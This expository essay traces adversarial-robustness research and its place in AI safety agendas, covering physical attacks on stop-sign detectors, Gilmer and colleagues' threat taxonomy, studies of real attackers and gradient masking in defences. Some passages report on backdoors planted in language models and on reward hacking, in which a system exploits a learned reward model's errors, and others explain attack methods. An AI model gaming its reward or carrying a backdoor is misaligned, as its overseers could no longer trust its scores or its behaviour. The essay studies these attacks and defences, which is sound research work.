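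By 2021 the argument had reached policymakers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a brief on adversarial examples by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, part of a series explaining AI safety. They called robustness a safety matter because people were starting to use machine learning where a failure could do significant harm, so the systems would need to become much more reliable. They gave the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures, which will probably work on colour pictures but cannot recognise a fish if it has never seen one. That failure is easy to predict, but adversarial examples are harder to guard against because people cannot always tell which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. The brief's introduction mentions text only as one of the things machine-learning systems can generate.

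### What the 2021 agenda asked for

The fullest of these agendas is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written the 2016 agenda, and the new one was partly a revision of it with five years of hindsight. It had four parts:

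- Robustness: withstanding attackers and rare events.
- Monitoring: detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour.
- Alignment: giving systems goals that match human values.
- Systemic safety: reducing wider risks, such as cyberattacks on the computers that run AI systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues now gave attackers a separate section. They wrote that they had focused on problems that greater capabilities could be expected to worsen, or that were otherwise likely to become more challenging "in this decade". This is close to a dated forecast, but it applies to their whole list of problems, and they did not say which of the two conditions adversarial robustness met.

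They also argued for starting early. Designers of the early internet had neglected security, and decades of patches had not fully fixed the problem. Expert review also could not replace testing over time, because a defence against attacks might look sound for years before anyone noticed a flaw. This had happened in the nineteenth century with a published proof of the four-colour theorem, a famous claim about colouring maps.

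The section on attackers begins with security software. A company might use a neural network to detect intruders or malware, and the network fails if attackers can disguise what they do. Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on the Lp threat model and its small perturbations. Someone writing malware has no reason to keep it almost identical to a harmless program, as long as it evades the detector. Someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the image or distort it in a way nobody has tried before. The authors therefore wanted research on attacks that people can see, and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

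Some of their suggestions favoured the defender. A self-driving car has several cameras, and a picture that fools one may conflict with what the others show. A defence could also adapt while the system is in use instead of staying fixed after training. If a developer keeps a model private and only lets people send it inputs, the developer may be able to defend it against attackers who can make few or no queries.

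This last point fits chat models better than the examples about malware and cars do, because companies often offer them only as an online service. However, a public service also gives attackers many attempts, so a defence that works against only a few queries could help little.

Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem out of three. Adversarial robustness got two for importance, which meant progress would directly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe. It got the lowest score for neglect because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They added that robustness to unforeseen attackers, which they considered most likely to matter, was still fairly neglected.

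### Where language models appeared

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed language models mainly under honesty, which they treated as part of monitoring, and not in their section on attackers. They complained that these models gave fluent but entirely fabricated explanations, and gave different ones when asked again. Larger models repeated more misconceptions, and some models gave worse answers than they were able to give. These failures mislead ordinary users without any attacker being involved.

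The discussion of backdoors does include an attacker. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, for example by adding doctored sentences to its training data. The model behaves normally until it encounters the attacker's chosen trigger, and a language model might then carry out a harmful series of actions. But this attacker has to interfere before or during training, whereas someone writing a jailbreak needs only a finished model.

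The paper comes closest to jailbreaks when it discusses dangerous capabilities that developers do not know their models have. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned arithmetic although nobody had set out to teach it. After the release of an image generator, users found that adding the name of a video-game engine to their requests greatly improved the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that future models, "when prompted carefully", might make it easy to produce harmful or illegal content, such as instructions for building bombs.

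That sentence describes much of what happens in a jailbreak, but it does not mention a model that has learned to refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues saw the problem as discovering what a model could do. They proposed testing models for hazardous capabilities, then preventing or removing any they found, and warned that it might be hard to tell whether a capability was gone or only obscured. The warning fits chat models well, since they may still be able to answer questions they have learned to refuse.

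The passage was perceptive, but it is only limited evidence that robustness researchers foresaw jailbreaks. The authors wrote "may", gave no date, and did not connect the passage with their section on attackers. They were aware of chatbots, and suggested elsewhere in the paper that research on controlling generated text could help make chatbots friendly and honest.

### When the attacker is another AI system

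The examples of malware detectors and copyright filters show only why robustness matters for security. The alignment part of the 2021 paper says it also matters for very advanced AI, because a learned objective must withstand a system that optimises against it.

The argument starts from the premise that what people want is hard to write down. Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, and a system can do well on the proxy while doing badly at the goal. In one boat-racing game, a program meant to win races learned to score more points by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

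A simple points system will not do for a complicated goal such as being helpful, so developers can train a neural network to supply the score. If r(x) is how good a piece of behaviour x really is, the network's score is

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

where e(x) is the network's error. The error may be small for the behaviour the network saw in training. The developers now train a second system to get the highest score it can, so it looks for

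$$x^* = \arg\max_x \hat r(x)$$

The second system can raise its score by behaving better, which raises r, or by finding behaviour that the network overrates, which raises e. Its training rewards both equally. The system will tend to find overrated behaviour if that is easier to find than good behaviour.

Suppose that a network scores possible behaviours and mistakenly rates one in 10,000 above every good one. A developer who checks 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of these mistakes. A system that compares 100,000 at random has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and will choose one because they score highest. The network is right 99.99% of the time in both cases, but it fails in the second because the system's search selects for its mistakes.

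This is the same kind of search that an attacker makes against an image classifier, except that the second system has no budget ε and can choose any available behaviour, however unlike the training examples. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that "we should seek to ensure adversarial robustness of learned reward functions" and that developers should test these functions regularly for loopholes.

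Amodei and colleagues made an earlier version of this argument in their 2016 agenda. A robot's reward might depend on abstract ideas that only a neural network could recognise, and that network could have adversarial examples. The robot might be able to exploit a reward that was far too high in even a single direction. It would be a powerful agent, while its reward function could not respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that the robot rates highly and a person rates poorly. This checking agent would have to be more powerful than the robot, at least in some sense, which is difficult if the robot is very capable.

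They also recognised that adversarial examples were only one cause of reward hacking. If developers notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. A more robust measurement would not prevent this, because the robot really has used the bleach and has not fooled a neural network. The developers chose the wrong thing to measure. Robustness is therefore needed for a safe learned objective, but it is not enough.

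Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made this argument central to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which is about existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. They asked for systems that could withstand "powerful optimizers", without assuming that an attack would be small, familiar or hard to see, or that a person would be there to check. They rated adversarial robustness three out of three for importance, although they called all their ratings rough.

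Their main concern was the robustness of a network that represents human values and scores another AI system's actions. If the network is hard enough to fool, they argued, the other system's best way to get a high score may be to do what people actually want. They thought a fully robust representation of human values should be safe to optimise.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "fully". Maximising the score is safe if the network scores every possible action correctly, but this assumes away the difficulty. Image researchers can measure robustness because they know that a slightly altered panda is still a panda. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for every action an advanced system might take.

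Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that developers had begun to use human feedback and reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as summarising and answering questions. In a common version of this training, one network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. The argument about learned objectives applies directly to this training, but Hendrycks and Mazeika brought it up to point out that satisfying users' preferences tends to make models more capable in general.

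The argument gives a reason to expect language models to learn to give answers that score well without being good, such as a false answer that sounds convincing. That would be an attack by the language model on the network that scores it, whereas a jailbreak is an attack on the language model by a person who uses it after training. Someone could therefore accept the argument without expecting anything in particular about jailbreaks.

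### From simple failures to advanced systems

The agendas also rely on a broader argument, which OpenAI states most directly in its post. When a simple system makes a mistake, there is a gap between what its designers wanted and what they built. Ordinary tests missed this gap, and people found it only by searching for bad inputs. Developers are likely to build more powerful systems by similar methods. Those systems may have similar gaps, and they can do more damage when they go wrong.

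Amodei and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that controls a power grid, wrongly concludes that a region is short of power, and overloads the grid. A person given the same conclusion as advice can ignore it, but an agent that acts on its own may do the damage before anyone intervenes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as a rough equation:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

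Hazard is how severe and common a source of danger is, exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Robustness research reduces vulnerability. If systems become more powerful and more widely used while vulnerability stays the same, the risk rises. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, so nobody can use the equation to calculate a risk. But it shows that the argument requires only that advanced systems keep making some mistakes, not that they make more than simple ones, and the agendas largely assumed they would keep making some. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves noted that more intelligent models could avoid some failures more easily, while also being more able to act destructively.

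A sceptic can object that an image classifier's mistakes are weak evidence about an advanced system's goals. A network that labels a panda a gibbon has misclassified a picture, but it has no goals. An advanced system could pursue a harmful goal even if it classified every picture correctly, and one with a good goal could still make occasional mistakes. DeepMind's categories separate these failures into specification and robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted research to move beyond classification, to cases where a system competently does the wrong thing. They imagined a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

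Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded part of the objection. In a sample safety assessment of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper on adversarial training, they acknowledged that Lp distances might turn out to be irrelevant to learned objectives. They replied that adversarial training was a general method, which researchers could apply to objectives once they had a suitable measure of distance, and that advanced systems might need robust vision anyway. But researchers would still have to find that measure, and it is much harder to measure the distance between two plans than the pixel-by-pixel distance between two pictures.

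A better reply is that an attacker measures a system's worst case, while ordinary testing measures its average. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability, so a system that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. This works when inputs arrive by chance. An attacker does not choose inputs by chance, and needs only one from the remaining 0.01%. If that input works every time, the attacker can make the system fail every time, and its four nines offer no protection. The altered panda is poor evidence of how the network usually behaves, but it is good evidence of what somebody can make it do.

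Hendrycks and Mazeika listed adversaries among the reasons why no real system is completely reliable. They recommended removing vulnerabilities to make attacks harder, so that attackers would try less often and achieve less. Defenders usually think about computer security this way, and it gives developers a goal to work toward even if every model has some inputs that make it fail.

The worst-case reply only partly answers the objection. It shows that a system with a good average record may fail when something searches for its weaknesses, but not that the system has harmful goals. The argument about learned objectives comes closer to showing that, because the mistakes it describes are in the network that defines the goal. A jailbreak requires only one wording that the chat model will not refuse, whatever the model's goals are and however reliably it refuses everyone else.

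## The view that small-perturbation attacks did not matter in practice

The safety agendas valued the altered panda image for what it suggested about other systems. Many papers on defences claimed that small perturbations were themselves a security threat, and from 2017 a number of researchers disputed this. Most of these sceptics doubted the Lp threat model, in which an attacker receives a picture and may change it only slightly, because they could think of few real attackers who would be limited in this way. They still did not think that learned systems were safe.

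### Road signs seen from a moving car

The usual example of a dangerous perturbation was one that made a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera captures the sign from many distances and angles, not in a single photograph. The pixels change with each view, so a perturbation that works in one frame may fail in the next.

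The four researchers, at the University of Illinois, tested this on YOLO, a detector, which finds and names the objects in a whole scene, whereas a classifier only labels the picture it receives. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs using three kinds of attack with a very large budget, printed the results on ordinary paper, and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. At a metre and a half, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, but it was already missing most of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections left to prevent.

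Lu and colleagues also altered signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier and tested YOLO on the prints. One of these attacks, however, worked better from further away. YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at half a metre and 7% at a metre and a half, while its rate on unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. They thought this perturbation had a coarser pattern, which a camera could still pick up from a distance. Each perturbation seemed to work best at a particular range.

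They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have ignored the error.

Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anybody could make an object that fooled a network from most viewpoints. If not, they saw a good prospect that adversarial examples would become "a curiosity with little practical impact". This is one of the few real forecasts in the debate, but it is conditional and concerns cameras. Their evidence also came from attacks that did not account for changing viewpoints, and an attacker who knew about the problem could plan for it.

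OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) answered the Illinois result within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. It confirmed that standard adversarial examples failed when the picture changed, even with a zoom of 0.2%. But it also presented a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier labeled as a computer or a monitor from a range of distances and angles. Anish Athalye, who did the work, told Quartz that he had first reproduced the Illinois result and then wondered whether "a determined attacker could break it".

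Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the full method. An ordinary attack looks for a change that works on one picture. Theirs looks for a change that works on average over many random views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the original and x′ is the altered version. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, from a collection T that the attacker chooses. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y* after the transformation. The second term penalises visible differences, measured by a distance d, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At every step, the program draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient for each, and moves x′ in the average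 direction.

For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface, and each t renders the object from a random position. The researchers had to compute gradients through the rendering to work out how to recolour the surface. In simulation, they recoloured ten objects for each of twenty target labels, and the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of random views on average.

They also 3D-printed two altered objects and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31, and was right in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

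This disproved the idea that a change of viewpoint protects a classifier. Athalye and colleagues also said they had shown conclusively that adversarial examples were a practical concern in real systems. That is harder to accept, because they had full access to a public classifier and their work involved no vehicle or product. They also found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation.

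Three of the four Illinois researchers then answered their own question about detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used frames from 12 videos of stop signs to calculate a single pattern that would fool the Faster RCNN detector in all of them. The successful patterns also fooled YOLO. A tiny change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked throughout the approach to a sign changed the sign drastically. They printed three such patterns at full size and drove past them. Two only occasionally fooled the detector, and the third, which had the most extreme colouring, did better.

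Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes another successful attack, in which stickers on a real stop sign made YOLO miss the sign in almost every frame of a video. So physical attacks on detectors were possible, but the ones that worked on the road were easy to see. They had little to do with the invisible changes that made adversarial examples famous, and an attacker willing to make visible changes has many other options.

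### Five degrees of freedom

In July 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton asked which of these options real attackers have. They surveyed the papers on defences against perturbations and found well over fifty that used the Lp threat model, with a starting picture drawn at random from the data. The papers often mentioned security as their purpose, but seldom named a real system where an attacker would face these limits and almost never discussed one at length.

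The researchers proposed that anyone studying a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each had in choosing what to submit, and looked for a real product or service that fit each level.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example |
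| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Playing innocent-sounding audio that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the necessary content | Getting an advertisement past a spam filter |
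| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side because they want to see the fight. They will put up with odd cropping, a wide border, or footage filmed from a television screen, all tricks that pirates already used. The attacker has to start from a particular video, as in the Lp threat model, but has no reason to keep the changes small.

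The voice assistant example needs more special assumptions, as Gilmer and colleagues admitted. It works only if someone in the room could become suspicious and the device does not announce what it has just done. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any noise that works.

Spam is the oldest example, and it is the closest to language models because the input is text. A spammer writes the whole message, which only has to deliver the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues praised earlier research on spammers who misspelled the words that filters looked for. That research started from an attack already in use and produced a filter that could handle it. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it was useful against the spam of its day. A jailbreak would belong in one of the last two rows of the table.

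As of 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a real system in which an attack would fail unless the change was undetectable, and had not found a compelling one. In many cases a less noticeable attack was better for the attacker, who could deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change could still make a visible one, or start from a different picture. The researchers allowed that a realistic case might turn up later.

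Even a realistic attack scenario would not have justified the usual practice of using p-norms to limit changes to an image. If an attacker shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, a person will hardly notice, but nearly every pixel value may change, and the p-norm of the difference is usually large. Two altered copies at the same Euclidean distance from an original can also look very different, one almost perfect and the other badly damaged. A norm ball therefore excludes many changes that people would miss, and enlarging it to include them also lets in changes that anybody would see.

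Besides the attacker's freedom to choose inputs, Gilmer and colleagues' scheme covered what the attacker knows, whether any mistake will do or only a particular one, and who moves first. The order matters a great deal because if the attacker commits to a method before the defender trains a model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In most of the papers on perturbations, the defender goes first and must cope with every attack that anybody might devise afterwards. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side keeps responding to the other, and defenders can do reasonably well without ever having an unbeatable filter.

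### Easier ways to get the same result

Gilmer and colleagues then went through the examples other papers had used to justify the standard rules, and asked in each case whether someone with the stated goal would choose a perturbation to achieve it.

In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues argued that somebody who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the stop sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car already have to make it safe at junctions where the sign is missing. They also have to make it safe when a pedestrian walks past in a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it. If the car can handle those situations, an altered sign adds little danger. Gilmer and colleagues also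 doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises fewer ordinary stop signs.

The comparison leaves out how long each attack lasts. A road crew will probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one with a few odd stickers on it, and an attacker may want the effect to last. Gilmer and colleagues had themselves listed longer use among the benefits of a subtle attack. Their argument shows that a subtle attack isn't worth the effort for most purposes, though it could still suit a patient attacker with an unusual aim.

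Other examples failed because a person checks the result. Some researchers had imagined perturbing a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver gains nothing if a misreading only sends the photograph to a human reviewer, who can still read the plate. A driver who wants to avoid fines would do better with spray or mud that hides the number from people too.

Attacks on cheques have the same problem. In Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*, Goodfellow suggested that somebody might sign a cheque that looked like $100 but that a cash machine would read as $1,000. He said he did not know of anyone using this kind of attack outside the laboratory. By 2018 he had co-authored a paper that argued against his example. A bank teller who looks at the image will see that the amount is wrong and reverse the payment, so a traditional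 forgery may work better because it also fools the teller.

Malware comes closer to a real threat, because malware writers do try to evade detectors that use machine learning. But they already produce viruses that encrypt themselves differently each time, and Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that such attackers would change only a few of the features the detector measures.

### Attacks that need no calculation

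If small perturbations are an unrealistic test, a defence that passes it may still fail against much simpler attacks. The simplest is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs, unaltered, until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a fraction μ of ordinary inputs, the chance of at least one error in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-\mu)^k$$

If a model has an error rate of 5%, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If a defence against perturbations raises the ordinary error rate to 13%, that chance rises to 94%. These rates are illustrative, but Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences increased the error on ordinary inputs. By this measure, those defences made the models less secure.

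Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 lecture that a real attacker can keep sending the input that worked, so one success may be enough.

Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for fun. Not Hotdog was a phone app that reported whether a photograph contained a hot dog, and users posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone, and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning or information about the model, and just tried things that seemed likely to work.

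The same researchers also gave attackers slightly more freedom and tested the best defence they could find, a network from the 2017 paper that had formulated adversarial training as two nested problems. Its developers had trained it on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had yet succeeded.

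In the first test, the attacker could change the background in any way but could not change the digit. Gilmer and colleagues counted every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the protected foreground. A person can easily read the digit whatever the background, but the network's accuracy under this attack was 0%.

The second test required even less skill. The researchers drew a line across the digit in a random direction, submitted the picture, and tried again with another line if the network classified it correctly. They used no knowledge of the network's parameters, design or training data. The median number of attempts before an error was 6.

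A better defence of the same kind would not have helped. The changes to the background were so large that a norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits, so no model could correctly give one answer throughout it. The 0% result did not contradict the developers' claims, which covered only small changes, and Gilmer and colleagues described it as unsurprising. But the tests undermined the hope that resistance to small changes would carry over to attackers with more freedom. They used handwritten digits, the easiest data in the field, where one would expect resistance to be most likely to carry over.

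Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to deal with simple attackers first. They suggested choosing several kinds of changes that keep a picture's content, such as lines, noise and rotations, then training the model on some of them and testing it on the rest. This would give a measurement that people could trust, though it would not guarantee safety against an intelligent attacker. By contrast, the worst case inside a norm ball is so hard to compute that later tests had overturned 18 defences, by Gilmer and colleagues' count.

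### Objections from a co-author

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it, and his objection appears in its own subsection. His co-authors had argued that if the attacker's goals and abilities are unknown, a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger part of the input space must be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume of the mistakes is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends more on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on other models.

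His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces exactly one altered copy of each picture. Together these copies take up no volume in the space of images, just as a set of separate points has no area. Yet most undefended models get them wrong very often, and an attacker can produce one with a single calculation. A defender who measured only the volume of errors would miss them.

He also thought that developers should decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up by estimating how often attacks will happen. Suppose that a defence costs C points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains G points on inputs from an attacker, and that a fraction q of all inputs come from an attacker. The defence is worth having if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

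$$qG > (1-q)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

On a large set of photographs, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using only if more than 7.1% of inputs were attacks, even though its gain under attack was about thirteen times its loss on ordinary pictures. A second defence was not the best choice at any rate of attack. Goodfellow warned that such figures are uncertain, partly because attackers may target a model more often if they know it is weak.

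How much weight the test-set attack deserves depends on how often a developer expects to be attacked. A developer who expects no attackers should care only about ordinary accuracy, and one who expects only attackers should care only about accuracy under attack. Goodfellow considered both assumptions unrealistic in most cases.

In a footnote, Goodfellow also objected to his co-authors' call for researchers either to adopt realistic rules or to justify small perturbations on grounds that probably had nothing to do with security. He argued that work on small perturbations could be useful basic research if it revealed something fundamental about deep networks, and that this might later help with the kinds of security the paper discussed.

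This fits the paper's history of its subject. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the norm ball in 2014, they meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems. Instead, the most successful defences trained directly on the toy problem, and their robustness seemed not to extend to other kinds of attack. In his lecture, Goodfellow compared the norm ball to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He called the problem clear and difficult enough to be interesting, but "not a current, applied security problem".

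By mid-2018, the person who had done most to popularise small perturbations agreed with the sceptics that such perturbations were not a realistic attack, but he still disagreed with them about what makes a model insecure. The volume of mistakes matters most if attackers guess, because a guess is more likely to land in a large region of mistakes than a small one. A few predictable mistakes are enough if attackers can calculate where to find them. The better account therefore depends on which method attackers use, and the paper had little systematic evidence about that.

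### What attackers were doing

Companies were poorly placed to supply evidence of attacks. Researchers at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. The shortage of known incidents in those years therefore proves little, because an organisation cannot report an attack it cannot detect. The research firm Gartner had already told companies in February 2019 to prepare for adversarial inputs, stolen models and corrupted data.

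*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), co-written by people at Microsoft Research, concludes that defences built into the learning algorithm had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind them. It attributes adversarial examples to fundamental flaws in deep networks, but argues that researchers should have tried to secure the whole system instead of the model alone.

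*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the fullest study of real attackers, appeared two days before the end of 2022. Academic researchers wrote it with people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. The idea grew out of a seminar in Germany that July, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". A survey presented there suggested that practitioners did not see why they should defend their models at all.

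Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks and no sign that anyone had used gradients.

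The sample is limited to pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient-based attack could make a detector confidently wrong, and the experts would never see such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim to have proved their title. On their poster they wrote that real attackers might compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and called for better methods of recognising such attacks afterwards. The study does show that simple tricks still worked against a modern detector, so attackers had much less reason to try anything harder.

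Their second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few messages reach. The filter bases its decision on all the layers and does not return it immediately. A spammer may not know that a model was involved, let alone what its output was. Most research on black-box attacks assumes that the attacker can send an input and see the model's output, an assumption that does not hold for this filter.

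The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries, the usual academic measure of the effort an attack takes, leaves out the time people spend on it. A criminal paying for that time might well have preferred the third-placed team's method.

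Academic work had mostly ignored the money and effort that attacks require. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that attackers choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, and that defenders should begin with the most likely threats. They saw value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and others who insisted on adaptive attacks had set a much higher standard, though they were asking a different question, which was whether a defence's claims are true.

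The sceptics' position has lasted in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch computer networks for intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection. Outsiders cannot see such a system's parameters, and its owners do not invite them to query it.

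The argument about attackers' effort applies to systems that use machine learning in general, so it covers chat models by implication, although all three cases concerned spam or phishing. It suggests that people would attack a chat model by guessing for as long as guessing worked. Guessing would also take less effort than on Facebook, because attackers would see a chat model's answer directly, usually within seconds.

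## The view that defenders would gain ground

Some researchers hoped that defences would improve. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, published in July 2018, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot described a field with several effective attacks and few strong countermeasures. They asked whether attackers would keep their advantage indefinitely, whether the two sides would keep overtaking each other, or whether defenders would eventually win for good. They did not claim to know, but they thought that tools for proving how a model behaves could give defenders a lasting advantage.

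### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training gave the hopeful view its best practical support. Szegedy and colleagues had the idea in 2013, but generating attacks during training took too much computation until the fast gradient sign method made them cheap. Madry and colleagues then wrote its two nested problems as one formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

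$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 is the average over labelled training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

The training program takes a batch of pictures and attacks each one with several small gradient steps, moving it back inside the norm ball whenever a step takes it outside. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so the program must compute new attacks for the next batch. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one.

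For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The attacker can lower a correct score by at most ε‖w‖<sub>1</sub>, which was about 47 in the earlier example. Ordinary training treats a score of 5 as nearly perfect, but adversarial training treats it as −42, a confident mistake, so it keeps adjusting the weights to raise the score, reduce the amount the attacker can subtract, or both.

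A deep network has no formula for the worst perturbation, so it can only be approximated. This matters because a network trained against a weak attack may learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust.

### Defences that hid their mistakes

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot reported this problem with the two best-known training methods of the time, adversarial training and defensive distillation. Both generally stopped attacks that used little computation, but attacks that used more, or that were developed on a substitute model, could still succeed. In defensive distillation, a developer trains one network in the usual way and then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. For a picture labelled "stop sign", the second network learns "95% stop sign, 5% yield sign", and its output changes more smoothly as the picture changes.

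The three researchers classed both methods as gradient masking, which hides the gradient but not the mistakes, as in the earlier example of a classifier that reports only "airplane". A simple case shows how complete the illusion can be. Suppose a classifier converts a score s into a probability p for the correct answer:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p. When s is 2, 1 − p is about 0.12, and the gradient gives the attacker a clear direction. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no signs, so the classifier answers every picture as before and makes the same mistakes. But the score of 2 becomes 200, and 1 − p falls to about 10<sup>−87</sup>, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A simple gradient-based attack then fails because it has no direction to move in, so the measured robust accuracy is high.

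If the gradient has vanished in the region around an input, an attacker can use a substitute model, or first take a random step, which may lead out of that region.

For years, researchers kept making the same mistake when testing defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers around 2024, Carlini demonstrated it on a defence published that year at a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary pictures. When he ran the paper's own attack on a subset of the data, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He reasoned that if one direction improved the model, the opposite direction should damage it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

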